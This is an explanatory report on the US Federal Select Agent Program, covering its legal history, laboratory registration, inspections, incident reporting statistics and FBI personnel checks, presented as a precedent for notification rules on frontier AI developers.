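# The US select agent program as a precedent for frontier AI notification: registration, personnel approval and incident reporting

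## How the select agent program registers laboratories

The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) controls who in the United States may hold select agents, which are pathogens and toxins the government has listed because they could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. The list includes the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, the toxin ricin, and the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease. Two federal agencies run the program together. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handles agents that threaten people, while a branch of the US Department of Agriculture, the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), handles agents that threaten animals and crops. An organisation that wants to work with a select agent must register with the program, obtain government approval for each person who will have access, and report any theft, loss or release at once.

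Governments have begun to ask for something that looks similar from the companies that build the most capable AI systems, so the program's record is of interest outside biology. A frontier model is among the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually define these models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, with a threshold such as 10²⁶. Training produces the model weights, the numbers the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Advance notification is information that a developer must give a government about itself, a planned or finished training run, or a model before its release.

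### From a mail-order purchase to a law on possession

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man and former member of the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered the plague bacterium, *Yersinia pestis*, by mail and received it. The supplier was the American Type Culture Collection in Rockville, Maryland, the world's largest repository of microorganisms. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Man Arrested Buying Bacteria Through Mail*, a telephone operator there alerted the authorities, and police seized the freeze-dried bacteria before anyone had reconstituted them. They also found hand grenade triggers, homemade explosive devices and detonating fuses.

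Prosecutors charged Harris with receiving stolen property, which carried a maximum of 18 months in jail and a $2,500 fine. Harris pleaded innocent, but later pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud over the order and received 18 months' probation, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*. Neither charge concerned plague itself, and prosecutors would have had little basis for a case if Harris had ordered honestly.

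The Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*, a short official history, traces section 511 of the 1996 Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act directly to the Harris purchase. The section required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the CDC's parent department, to write rules on transfers of select agents. The University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *New Federal Provisions to Regulate Hazardous Substances* told the university's staff that, from 15 April 1997, anyone who wanted to send or obtain a select agent had to register with the CDC, pay a site fee and accept possible CDC inspections. The same requirements applied to commercial suppliers, universities, government agencies and private individuals.

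The law's weakness was that it applied only to shipping. A laboratory that already had plague in its freezer, and had no plan to send or receive any, did not have to register. At an oversight hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives during the 106th Congress (1999–2001), the chairman, Fred Upton, complained of "inadequate controls on who can possess these deadly agents" and described the 1996 Act as a first attempt at some control over transfers.

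In October 2001 someone sent four letters laced with anthrax through the US mail. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, 22 people fell ill and five died, and decontaminating the affected offices cost more than $23 million. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed that year, made it a crime to possess a select agent without a justification such as research and barred certain categories of people, now called restricted persons, from any access.

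In July 2002, in an early use of the new offence, federal prosecutors charged Tom Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, with unjustified possession of a select agent. Foral had kept two vials of anthrax-infected animal tissue after a professor told him to clear out a laboratory freezer, and visiting FBI agents found them. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2003), a student newspaper, reported that the samples posed no direct threat to health, though officials argued that someone might have cultured anthrax from them. Many scientists answered that keeping a large collection of reference samples is an ordinary part of research. A criminal offence of this kind punishes possession after the fact, and it gave the government no record of which laboratories held anthrax.

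The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, along with a companion act for agriculture, was meant to fill that gap. *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002), the first rule under the act, appeared in the Federal Register on 13 December 2002 and, as its title suggests, covered possession and use as well as transfer. From then on, a laboratory needed a certificate for the select agents and toxins it kept, even if it never shipped any.

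The change had to be gradual because laboratories across the country already held listed agents. In November 2003, a second rule let the agencies issue provisional certificates and grant individuals provisional access while security checks were still under way. Without that rule, the ban on possession without a certificate would presumably have stopped a good deal of legitimate work until the checks were finished. The final rule followed on 18 March 2005, and the Federal Register (2005) describes the whole sequence. That rule, as amended, is still in force.

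### The list and its Tier 1 class

The eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the government's continuously updated online text of the regulation, has 36 entries for agents that threaten human health and eight for "overlap" agents that threaten both people and animals. The Department of Agriculture keeps separate lists for diseases that affect only animals or only plants. The agencies periodically review all the lists and add or remove entries.

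The regulation specifies which forms and amounts of a listed agent are controlled. Select agents include nucleic acids that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, and genetically modified versions of anything on the list. The rules exclude pathogens in their natural environment that nobody has collected or cultivated, and pathogens that a laboratory has killed by a procedure of proven effectiveness. Several toxins are controlled only when one principal investigator, the scientist who directs the project, has more than a set amount, such as 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin or 1,000 milligrams of ricin.

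A scientist may also apply, with supporting evidence, to have a weakened strain excluded. If the agency agrees, it publishes the exclusion so that others can use the strain too. The rules apply again if anyone restores the strain's virulence. APHIS received one new request of this kind in 2024, for a strain of African swine fever virus, and refused it.

The government classes some select agents as Tier 1 because it judges that they carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, with the most potential for mass casualties or for devastating effects on the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. Thirteen of the 44 entries in the human and overlap lists are Tier 1, including the agents of anthrax, plague and smallpox and the Ebola, Marburg and Nipah viruses. Entities that hold a Tier 1 agent face extra security rules. In 2024, 119 of the program's 230 registered entities had a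 Tier 1 agent on their certificates.

### One laboratory's path to a certificate

A private university that wants to study *Yersinia pestis*, the plague bacterium that Harris bought, would apply to the CDC because the bacterium is only on the human list. An applicant that wants to study only agricultural agents would apply to APHIS, and one that wants to study overlap agents, or a mix of human and agricultural agents, could apply to either agency.

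The university applies using APHIS/CDC Form 1. It describes the facility, lists the agents it wants and the people who will have access to them, and describes the work and where it will take place. This ties each agent to known people, a stated purpose and particular rooms. FSAP keeps the answers in a national database, which registered entities also use to submit later changes and reports.

The university must designate a Responsible Official, who ensures compliance and reports to the government. Under the eCFR, this person must know the regulations, have authority to act for the university, and be physically present at the site; supervision by telephone or video is not enough. The official must also ensure that someone inspects every registered space each year and that the university documents any faults and their correction. If the official leaves, the university must tell the CDC or APHIS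 immediately, and it may keep possessing or using its agents only if it appoints a government-approved successor. The university can name alternates to cover absences.

The university, the managers who control its select agent work, its Responsible Official and every scientist with access must pass a security risk assessment, which is an FBI records check. Government agencies and public universities are exempt from the checks on the institution and those managers, but their Responsible Officials and scientists with access must still be assessed.

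The university also submits three written plans with its application. The security plan must be based on a risk assessment of the site and cover physical security, the inventory and the computer systems that control access. For most select agents, the required measures are those one would expect of a careful laboratory, such as locked freezers and an approved escort for any cleaner or repair worker who might come near the agents. For Tier 1 agents like plague, the university must do much more. It must assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it afterwards. It must place at least three barriers between an intruder and the bacteria, and install an intrusion alarm. It must also either establish that guards or police can arrive within 15 minutes or build barriers that will delay an intruder until they do. The rules for smallpox are stricter still, requiring four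 barriers, including a perimeter fence, and a Top Secret clearance for anyone with independent access.

The biosafety plan deals with accidents, describing the hazards of each agent, the protective equipment and containment that staff will use, and the methods for disinfecting or destroying contaminated material. Tier 1 work also requires an occupational health program. The incident response plan sets out what people will do after a theft, loss or release, or during a storm, power cut or bomb threat, and includes names, telephone numbers and lines of authority. The university must review all three plans and test them in a drill at least once a year.

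After reviewing the form, the program arranges an inspection. The regulation permits an inspection before registration but does not require one. In its annual report for 2024, however, the Federal Select Agent Program says that inspectors normally check the information on the form against the site, and that it issues the certificate once the applicant has met every requirement.

The certificate covers specific agents and activities at one physical location, and lasts three years at most. The location may be a room, a building or a group of buildings, as long as the Responsible Official can do the job there. A university registered to hold plague in a laboratory on its main campus cannot use that certificate to hold anthrax or to open another laboratory across town. While the certificate lasts, the university must meet the requirements for every agent listed on it, even if it holds none of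 them.

A registered laboratory still needs approval for each transfer of a select agent. A supplier may send the agent only to a recipient whose certificate covers it, and only after the CDC or APHIS has authorised that transfer on a separate form. The authorisation expires after 30 days, or immediately if the facts supporting it change. The recipient must confirm receipt within two business days and notify the CDC or APHIS if the package is more than 48 hours late. An order like Harris's would fail at this stage even if the telephone operator noticed nothing suspicious. FSAP approved 231 transfers in 2024, down from 463 in 2015.

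### Changes, inspections and sanctions

A certificate is tied to specific activities, so it goes out of date quickly as research plans change. If the plague scientists want to begin a new line of work, move to another room or add a second pathogen, the Responsible Official must first apply for an amendment and wait for written approval. The agency can require another inspection or revised plans before approving the amendment.

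Most of the paperwork consists of amendments to registrations. In 2024 the program reviewed and approved 960 amendments, about four for every registered entity. Of these, 794 concerned scientists' work objectives (551 modified an objective, 126 added one and 117 removed one). Another 47 modified a room or suite, and 46 replaced a Responsible Official. The total excludes simpler changes, such as removing a person from the registration or updating contact details, which go through the database more or less automatically.

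Inspectors may arrive unannounced at any site where regulated work is done, and may copy its records. Those records must include a log of entries to the areas that contain select agents and an inventory of every agent in long-term storage, with its source, its location and the name of anyone who moves it. The program carried out 196 inspections in 2024. The CDC's division led 119, its APHIS counterpart led 24, and the two ran 53 jointly.

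| Type of inspection | What inspectors look at | Number in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Selected parts of a registration with the highest risk of compliance problems | 141 |
| Renewal | The whole facility and its documents, typically every three years | 24 |
| Amendment assessment | Space and documents for a proposed change | 15 |
| Maximum containment | Laboratories that work at the highest biosafety level | 9 |
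| New entity | Everything in a first application | 5 |
| Compliance | The registration, with a focus on compliance issues | 2 |

About seven in ten of these visits were therefore partial checks of the places where inspectors expected problems. Reviews of a whole facility were much rarer.

When inspectors find serious departures from the rules, the program can invite the entity to join a voluntary corrective action plan, under which the entity sets its own target dates and FSAP monitors progress. An entity that declines has 30 days to correct the problems or face suspension or revocation of its registration. An entity whose registration is suspended or revoked must immediately stop using the agents, secure them, and follow the government's instructions on what to do with them. The program can also refer a case to investigators who may seek civil penalties.

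The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) did not suspend or revoke any registrations in 2024. Two entities were on corrective action plans, one since 2020, and FSAP referred one entity for investigation over its inventory and records. It has not referred more than seven entities in any year since 2015.

The program may well be right that most entities comply, but the small number of compliance issues it cites is weak evidence. A regulator that prefers correction to punishment will report few suspensions whatever its inspectors find, and FSAP's use of corrective action plans suggests that it has this preference. The figures also cover only issues that inspectors found or entities disclosed.

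### The size and speed of the system

The program registers far fewer entities than most licensing regimes. At the end of 2024 it had 230, of which 36% were academic, 29% state or local government, 17% commercial, 13% federal and 5% private non-profit. The total was 291 in 2015 and has fallen in most years since, with small rises in 2022 and 2024. Over the decade, 105 entities withdrew. To withdraw, an entity has to prove that it has destroyed all its select agents or transferred them to another registered entity. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed to hold any.

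Registration can take years. FSAP had 15 applications from new entities before it in 2024, of which three had arrived that year, six in 2023, four in 2022 and two in 2019. It approved seven during the year, and applicants withdrew two. The other six were still under review at the end of December, the oldest of them from 2022. FSAP approved one of the 2019 applications and the other was withdrawn, each after at least four years. The program gives no reason for delays this long, which could be due to unfinished laboratories as easily as to slow review.

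The evidence on speed is better for entities that are already registered. The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) aims to send a final inspection report within 30 business days, counted from the Monday after the visit. According to its summary for 2025, it sent 164 final reports that year, 88% of them on time, and took an average of 19 business days. In each of the three previous years, every report was on time. Of the 20 late reports in 2025, 19 were delayed by the lapse in government funding between 1 October and 12 November, when both parent departments cut back staffing and operations. Those 19 took between 38 and 57 business days, and the other late report missed the target by one day.

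For the most urgent problems, the program sends warnings through a faster channel, with a target of ten business days. It sent two in 2025, after four and eight days. Those times are respectable for a public agency, but they measure only how fast the findings go out, so an inspection that missed something important would still count as on time.

The newest annual report in CDC's list of *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* covers 2024 and came out on 10 September 2025. The list also includes the 2025 inspection summary, from June 2026. Registration figures for 2025 are therefore not yet available to compare with the timeliness figures.

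### Notification, registration and licensing

The word "registration" understates what the program requires, and it can mislead anyone who uses the program as a model for other fields. A government might make any of three distinct demands.

Notification means telling the government about an activity, which may then go ahead whether or not anybody replies. Registration, in its everyday sense, means getting onto an official list, and an applicant who fills in the form properly can expect to be added. Licensing makes an activity unlawful until the agency permits it, so the applicant has to wait for a decision, and the agency may refuse.

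By that test a select agent registration is a licence. Under the eCFR text, nobody outside the stated exemptions may possess, use or transfer a select agent without a certificate. The government can refuse one if the applicant does not meet the rules, if the people in charge are restricted persons or if a federal agency reasonably suspects them of links to terrorism. It can also refuse if it decides this is necessary to protect public health and safety, which gives it wide discretion. A rejected applicant has 30 days to appeal, but the refusal remains in force during the appeal. The two applicants from 2019 had no right to begin while they waited. Amendments to a registration also need prior approval. A few kinds of restricted experiment, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors would use against it, need separate approval even if the laboratory has a certificate.

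The program requires only notification in places where permission would come too late or add little. When the government brought the SARS coronavirus and the Lujo and Chapare viruses under the rules in 2012, some laboratories already had them. Everyone who held one of the three had to tell the CDC by 4 December 2012. Holders with no existing registration then had until 3 April 2013 to meet the full requirements, so the CDC could find out who had the viruses four months before that deadline. A smaller exception covers samples used to test whether a laboratory can identify a pathogen correctly. A sender may ship these without prior authorisation if it reports the agent and the recipient at least seven days ahead.

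The largest exemption covers hospitals and diagnostic laboratories. A hospital that finds plague in a patient's blood did not plan to hold a select agent and could not have applied for registration beforehand. It is exempt if it reports the finding (immediately for plague and other agents of high concern), keeps the specimen secure and, for most agents, destroys the material or transfers it to a registered entity within seven days. A laboratory that wants to keep the material must register. In 2024 FSAP received 1,484 such reports, of which unregistered laboratories sent roughly 360 (23% of those that went to the CDC and 44% of those that went to APHIS).

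## What the theft, loss and release reports show

Registration gives the government a record of who holds each select agent, but the government usually learns of an accident or a missing vial only when the laboratory reports it. Section 73.19 of the select agent regulation requires these reports from anyone who has a select agent, including the hospitals and diagnostic laboratories that are exempt from registration.

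### The reporting duty, with a needlestick as an example

A theft is the unauthorised taking of a select agent, and a loss is a failure to account for one. A release is either an occupational exposure or an escape beyond the primary barriers of containment. Those barriers are the equipment closest to the agent, such as sealed containers and biological safety cabinets (ventilated enclosures that keep infectious droplets away from the worker). The eCFR defines occupational exposure broadly, to include any reasonably anticipated contact with the agent through the skin, eyes, mucous membranes, airways or a wound in the course of someone's duties. A release can therefore happen even if nobody falls ill and the agent never leaves the room.

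If a scientist at the university with the plague laboratory pricks a finger with the needle while injecting a mouse, the scientist must tell the Responsible Official at once, and the university must immediately notify the CDC by telephone, fax or email. HHS OIG's *Entities' Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018), a study by the health department's inspector general, takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours. The notice must give the strain of the bacterium, its estimated quantity, the time and duration of the release, the room, and whether anything got out of the building. It must also give the number of people who may have been exposed, the hazards, and what the university has done so far, such as starting the scientist on antibiotics.

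The university then has seven calendar days to submit Form 3, the written report. It should attach documents such as entry logs, operating procedures and the results of its own investigation. A laboratory that is unsure whether an accident counts as a release should report it and let the CDC decide.

The CDC logs the report, judges whether a release happened and how much risk it posed to the public, and looks for what contributed to it. It may send inspectors. If it confirms the release, it writes to the university with its findings and steps to make a repeat less likely. The university must reply, and the CDC keeps the file open until it considers the problems solved.

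If a vial of plague bacteria went missing from the freezer instead, the university would also have to notify law enforcement immediately and tell the CDC which agencies it had contacted. It would have to report the loss even if someone found the vial an hour later. FSAP passes every report of a theft or loss to the FBI.

### The record since 2003

The 2002 act requires the health and agriculture departments to tell Congress each year the number and type of these notices they have received. CDC (2017) released the reports for 2003 to 2015 in response to a freedom of information request. The table combines them with USDA and HHS's *Report to Congress* (2021), which covers 2020, and the program's own figures for 2024. None of these reports records a confirmed theft.

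| Period | All reports | Losses | Releases | Laboratory workers ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2003 to 2006 | 83 | 28 | 46 | 7 |
| 2007 | 71 | 9 | 58 | 1 |
| 2008 | 116 | 13 | 103 | 1 |
| 2009 | 243 | 17 | 196 | 1 |
| 2010 | 275 | 25 | 250 | 2 |
| 2011 | 247 | 12 | 235 | 1 |
| 2012 | 247 | 9 | 238 | 0 |
| 2013 | 219 | 20 | 199 | 1 |
| 2014 | 195 | 10 | 185 | 2 |
| 2015 | 245 | 12 | 233 | 0 |
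| 2020 | 171 | 13 | 158 | 1 |
| 2024 | 282 | 9 | 273 | 0 |

The losses and releases are as laboratories first reported them. In some years they do not add up to the total because officials had set aside reports that involved no select agent or did not fit the definitions. Officials did not always do this at the same stage. For 2008 they dropped 38 of the 154 forms they received before counting, while for 2009 they counted all 243 and then set 30 aside.

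A second count comes from the first detailed study of the reports, published in 2012 by three CDC officials, Henkel, Miller and Weyant. According to Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, they found 727 reports from 2004 to 2010: 88 of losses, 639 of releases and none of thefts. The reports to Congress give 788 for February 2003 to 2010. The study starts almost a year later, which explains part of the gap, and different handling of doubtful reports probably explains more of it. The study may also leave out some reports that went only to the agriculture department, since CIDRAP News' *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013) describes it as a count of reports submitted to the CDC.

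A bigger problem in comparing years is that the departments changed what they meant by a "confirmed" release. For 2003 to 2006, they told Congress that they had confirmed only five of the 46 releases laboratories had reported. At that time they confirmed a release only if someone fell ill, so they did not count another 23 cases in which people had possibly been exposed and were treated as a precaution. For 2014, they confirmed any incident that met the regulatory definition of a release, and 168 of 185 did. Most of the apparent increase from five to 168 comes from that change and from fuller reporting.

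Most of the losses had mundane explanations. Of the 28 in the first period, 12 were incomplete shipments and 10 were vials missing from an inventory, which investigators attributed to poor record-keeping. Three involved infected mice, which investigators believed other mice had eaten or staff had mistakenly sterilised with the bedding. Two packages were late, one because of a hurricane, and the FBI traced another to Belgium, where someone had incinerated it. Of the nine losses in 2024, one was recovered and the other eight were record-keeping problems, such as a vial that someone had used or destroyed without updating the inventory.

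Confirmed losses are rare. Henkel and colleagues found one confirmed loss among 3,412 transfers, a sample of the fungus *Coccidioides immitis* that the FBI concluded had been destroyed at a commercial shipping facility. This appears to be the one confirmed loss that the departments reported to Congress for 2007. The departments confirmed two more in 2013. One was a vial of Guanarito virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever, and the other was a patient's sample that never reached the laboratory for tularaemia testing.

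The absence of thefts from the reports is only partly reassuring, because a theft could be misclassified or go unnoticed. The FBI often has to settle for the most likely explanation of a loss, as it did in 2012 when it concluded that a laboratory had probably thrown out a missing agent with its medical waste. Counting stored vials is also a poor way to detect theft of an agent that grows, because someone could start a new culture from a few drops and leave the original vial in place.

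### Where the exposures happen

Of the 273 release reports in 2024, 83 came from registered entities and 190 from unregistered laboratories. The Federal Select Agent Program agreed with the laboratories that 42 of the incidents carried minimal or no risk of exposure, and the breakdown suggests that all 42 were at registered entities. In 224 of the other 231, employers provided occupational health care, such as blood tests, symptom monitoring or antibiotics. Of the 945 people who received it, 876 (93%) were at unregistered laboratories.

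The 2020 release reports, which USDA and HHS sorted by cause, help explain this. Of the 89 reports from unregistered laboratories, 84 involved someone handling an agent outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment, compared with only eight of the 69 from registered entities. Registered entities mostly reported failed equipment, spills, faulty protective clothing and needlesticks, which are the accidents one would expect among people who know what they are handling.

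A diagnostic laboratory often does not know that it is handling a select agent. A technician who receives a blood sample from a feverish patient may grow the bacteria on a plate, examine them at an open bench as with other samples, and learn only later that they were *Brucella*. By then several colleagues may have breathed the same air. That would explain why unregistered laboratories provided care to between four and five people per report in 2024, compared with about two for registered laboratories. Unregistered laboratories filed about one release report that year for every two select agents they reported finding.

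Most reported exposures therefore happen in laboratories that are not registered with the program. Background checks, intrusion alarms and approved security plans do not protect a technician who doesn't know that a plate contains a select agent. Faster identification and routinely opening unknown cultures inside a biosafety cabinet would help more. The government knows about these exposures only because laboratories that don't have to register must still report them.

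This does not prove that registered laboratories are safer per worker, because the program had approved 8,902 people for access at the end of 2024 but publishes no matching figure for diagnostic staff. Its counts also include people who may not have been exposed. The departments told Congress that some of the 908 people listed as at risk in 2015 may never have had contact with a live agent.

### No deaths, but some infections

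The Federal Select Agent Program states that, since 2003, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers, no reported illness or death among the public, and no outbreaks of animal or plant disease. Nothing in the reports contradicts this statement, but it is carefully worded and does not cover illness among laboratory workers.

At least 17 laboratory workers fell ill in the years covered by the table. Most had brucellosis, tularaemia or Q fever, bacterial diseases that people can catch by inhaling very few organisms. Three workers caught tularaemia because someone had misidentified the strain, so they handled it with too little protection. Some of the 17 worked in unregistered places, including a veterinary clinic and a veterinary teaching hospital, so the phrase "regulated laboratories" may exclude them.

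The two early series agree closely on this point. Henkel and colleagues counted 11 infections from 2004 to 2010, none of them fatal or passed on to anyone else, and the reports to Congress describe 12 ill workers up to the same date. The study seems to omit two people who got conjunctivitis from Newcastle disease virus, an agricultural agent, and to include a *Coccidioides* infection that the reports to Congress do not mention.

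The study reports a rate of 1.6 infections a year per 10,000 authorised workers at registered facilities. It describes this as low compared with the rates of occupational illness in scientific research and development generally, which ranged from 15.9 to 22.3 per 10,000. The comparison favours the registered facilities because the general figures cover all work-related illness, while the select agent figure covers only infections with listed agents.

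The true number of infections is probably higher, because mild ones are easy to miss. In 2015 annual blood tests at two laboratories found that three workers had developed antibodies to a select agent. None had felt ill and nobody could identify an accident, although two also worked with sheep, a common source of Q fever. The regulation does not require these tests, and many laboratories do not run them. In 2012 two workers developed antibodies to the Q fever bacterium and one had symptoms, but officials did not count either as a confirmed laboratory infection because both had other possible sources of exposure.

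A 2008 case most seriously challenges the program's claim about animals. A routine test found brucellosis in a cow from a disease-free herd next to a facility researching the disease. The departments treated this as a release and suspended the research, and the agriculture department imposed a $425,000 penalty. The bacterium had escaped from the research and infected an animal outside the facility, although one infected cow is not an outbreak.

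### Why a rising count can be good news

Reports to the CDC rose from 16 in 2004 to 269 in 2010, according to CIDRAP News. Only one or two workers fell ill each year from 2007 to 2010, while total reports almost quadrupled, which suggests that much of the increase came from better reporting rather than more dangerous laboratories. A serious infection is hard to hide, because the patient sees a doctor, who orders tests. A needlestick that causes no illness can go unnoticed outside the laboratory, so whether it is reported depends much more on whether people know the rules and are willing to follow them.

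The timing fits this explanation. The National Select Agent Registry's *SA Gram*, a bulletin for registered laboratories, lists guidance on theft, loss and release reports from February 2008 and further worked scenarios from June 2010. Henkel and colleagues also thought outreach and education probably caused the rise. Unregistered laboratories, which had the most to learn about the rules, were sending slightly more than half of the reports by 2009.

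An Army laboratory is a clearer example because it counted how often people entered its rooms. In 2010 the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases recorded six incidents in 11,011 entries to its maximum-containment laboratories, a rate of 0.054%. In 2011 the rate was 0.261%, almost five times as high, because the institute had begun to log pinholes and small tears in the outer layer of gloves. Possible exposures in those laboratories fell from three to one over the same period.

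The more recent rise is harder to interpret. Between 2020 and 2024, annual release reports rose from 89 to 190 for unregistered laboratories and from 69 to 83 for registered entities. Better reporting could explain this, but so could more testing or more infected patients. 2020 was also an unusual starting year for all laboratories.

An entity that reports no incidents may be failing to report them. HHS OIG found that 201 of 275 registered entities had reported no theft, loss or release from 2013 to 2015. The CDC worried that some of them were under-reporting and asked OIG to find out more. OIG surveyed 21 entities, seven of which had never filed a report, and found no evidence that any of them was under-reporting.

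That finding deserves little weight. The investigators picked the sample by hand and did not verify the answers. Their main check on the seven entities that had filed no reports was that CDC inspectors had not cited them for failing to report, but an inspector would often have no way to discover a needlestick that nobody wrote down. The office that asked the questions can also fine laboratories, which gave respondents a reason to be guarded. However, there is an innocent explanation for at least some of the non-reporting. The seven had an average of three laboratories each, compared with nine for the entities that had reported, so they had fewer opportunities for accidents.

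The survey is more informative about why people might not report. Ten of the 21 entities named an obstacle, and eight of those mentioned fear of the consequences, such as punishment or a damaged reputation. One suggestion was to create a separate form for releases, because a form that also covers theft makes a laboratory accident look like a crime. Joseph Kanabrocki, a biosafety dean at the University of Chicago, had made a similar argument to CIDRAP News five years earlier. Fear may not explain every failure to report, and when Texas A&M University did not report infections, the failure to report itself caused the damage.

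### How Canada records causes

Canada has run a national reporting system for laboratory incidents since December 2015, and it covers many more organisms than the American one. Canadian law ranks pathogens in four risk groups, and anyone licensed to work with the three highest must report exposures. These groups include common bacteria such as *Staphylococcus aureus* as well as the agents of bioterrorism. A hospital laboratory that grows ordinary bacteria from patients therefore has a licence in Canada, but would not need to register with FSAP.

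The Canadian system differs from the American one mainly in what happens after the first report. A Canadian laboratory must send a follow-up report that sets out the root causes of the exposure and the corrective actions it has taken. It chooses one or more causes from standard categories, such as human error, faulty procedures, training, supervision, equipment and communication. The American reports to Congress sort releases by what happened, such as a spill or a needlestick, while the Canadian system also records the causes.

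*Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) reports 361 confirmed exposures from 2016 to 2022, affecting 781 people, 25 of whom had a confirmed or suspected infection. Laboratories cited 863 root causes, of which 24% concerned standard operating procedures, 21% human factors and 13% equipment.

The share for procedures fell from 34% in 2016 to 23% in 2022. Most of the fall came in a single year, from 36% in 2017 to 22% in 2018, while the share for human factors rose from 13% to 22%. In March 2018 the agency added questions to the form with specific examples of human factors. Laboratories probably began to describe the same kinds of accident differently, which raised the share for human factors and lowered the share for procedures. Balbontin and colleagues instead suggest that investigations may have prompted laboratories to improve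 their written procedures.

*Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed exposures affecting 132 people, with one confirmed and two suspected infections. Laboratories cited human factors in 62% of the exposures. Half of the reports arrived within five days of the incident, the shortest delay since 2020. There were 67.5 exposures per 1,000 licences, compared with an average of 55.5 over the previous eight years. The difference was not statistically significant, and the agency's efforts to explain the rules may have contributed to it.

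The Canadian data support the American evidence about where exposures happen. Government public health laboratories had 262 exposures per 1,000 licences in 2024 and hospitals had 157, both far above the overall rate. Tran and colleagues read the written descriptions and found that many exposures began when someone worked on a culture at an open bench without knowing how dangerous it was.

The two countries' totals are not comparable. Canada excludes reports that it rules out on investigation (31 in 2024) and incidents in unlicensed laboratories, which make up most of the American count. It also relies on laboratories to diagnose their own mistakes, and Tran and colleagues accept that some exposures may go unreported. Even so, a safety officer can learn much more about what usually goes wrong and why from the Canadian data than from the published American figures.

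### What the public is allowed to know

American secrecy comes partly from the 2002 act, which restricts what federal agencies may release about particular laboratories, including theft, loss and release notices and documents that would link a listed agent to a named site. A public list of the laboratories that hold plague would be useful to a thief. When CDC released the reports to Congress in 2017, it cited this part of the law for the passages it had blacked out.

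Because of the restriction, a reader of those reports can learn that a laboratory lost a vial of Guanarito virus in 2013, but not which laboratory. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the same few places have repeated accidents, which leaves Congress and the program's own staff to spot such patterns. For 2007, the departments referred six reports from a single entity for investigation and did not name it.

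Until 2016 the public also had little access to the national totals. The law required the departments to report to Congress every year, but their first report, sent in November 2007, covered almost four years. The report for 2014 was not ready until February 2016. In it, the departments said they were looking for ways to release more combined data, which would inform the public without identifying any site.

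On 30 June 2016, after running for 13 years, the program published its first annual report for the public, with 2015 figures on registrations, inspections, transfers, and thefts, losses and releases. In *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released* (2016), the CDC describes the report as part of the response to an internal CDC review and to a federal committee's recommendations on the select agent rules.

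The public version can still be less informative than what Congress receives. The program's annual report for 2024 gives examples of what may cause a release, such as animal bites, spills and needlesticks, but not how many releases each caused. The departments gave Congress that breakdown for 2020, separately for registered and unregistered laboratories. It became public because the campaign group Judicial Watch obtained it through a freedom of information request.

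## Bruce Ivins and the approval of personnel

The program's main precaution against deliberate misuse is that the government decides who may have access to a select agent, whereas theft, loss and release reports reach it after something has gone wrong. Under the eCFR text, anyone who could gain possession of an agent has access, so a technician with a key to the freezer needs approval even if they never open it.

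### What the FBI checks

The Responsible Official first adds the person to the laboratory's registration. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*, the CDC or APHIS then issues an identifying number, and the applicant completes form FD-961. The official signs the form, and the laboratory sends it with two fingerprint cards to the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group in West Virginia. In 2003, when laboratories first had to put their existing staff through this process, the group received 9,720 applications. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program*, several thousand lacked information or had illegible fingerprints.

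FBI analysts compare the applicant's fingerprints with criminal, immigration and military databases and with Canadian police records. They also search for court records, warrants, firearms refusals, terrorist watch-list entries, and mental health records from the Departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs. The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) also lists classified FBI databases, which include current federal investigations. Every step is a search of records, and none involves interviewing the applicant's colleagues or doctors.

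The analysts look for restricted persons, whom *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* in the U.S. Code defines on nine grounds. The table shows how many people the government barred on each ground in 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program.

| Ground | People barred in 2024 |
|---|---|
| In the United States unlawfully | 7 |
| Convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison | 6 |
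| Unlawful user of a controlled drug | 3 |
| Under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison | 1 |
| "Adjudicated as a mental defective", or committed to a mental institution | 1 |
| Fugitive from justice | 0 |
| National of a country that the US lists as supporting terrorism (unless a US permanent resident), or agent of its government | 0 |
| Dishonourable discharge from the armed forces | 0 |
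| Member or agent of a terrorist organisation | 0 |

These grounds leave little room for judgement. The FBI tells applicants that it can bar someone who has used marijuana within the past year, even in a state where the drug is legal. A foreign scientist whose only document is a work permit does not qualify, because the permit does not confer legal immigration status. Some of the seven people in the first row may have been in that position. A restricted person who knowingly possesses a select agent faces up to ten years in prison.

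The government can also refuse a person on the discretionary grounds that apply to laboratories, including suspected links to terrorism or suspected work for a foreign power.

Approval lasts at most three years, after which the person must apply again. The FBI receives an automatic notice if police arrest an approved person. Anyone denied approval has 180 days to appeal in writing.

### What 18 refusals can show

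The program had 8,902 approved people at the end of 2024. It granted 4,210 approvals that year, including renewals and approvals for people who work at more than one entity, and barred 18 people. Four people appealed and none succeeded. The program barred between 10 and 30 people in every year from 2015 to 2023. By July 2024 the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments since the program began and had restricted 500 people, about one for every 177 assessments.

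The low rate means that the check rarely stops a laboratory from employing someone it wants. The rate does not measure how many dangerous people applied or how many of them passed. It may also understate the effect of the rules, since the grounds for denial are public and a laboratory has little reason to put forward someone it expects the FBI to reject.

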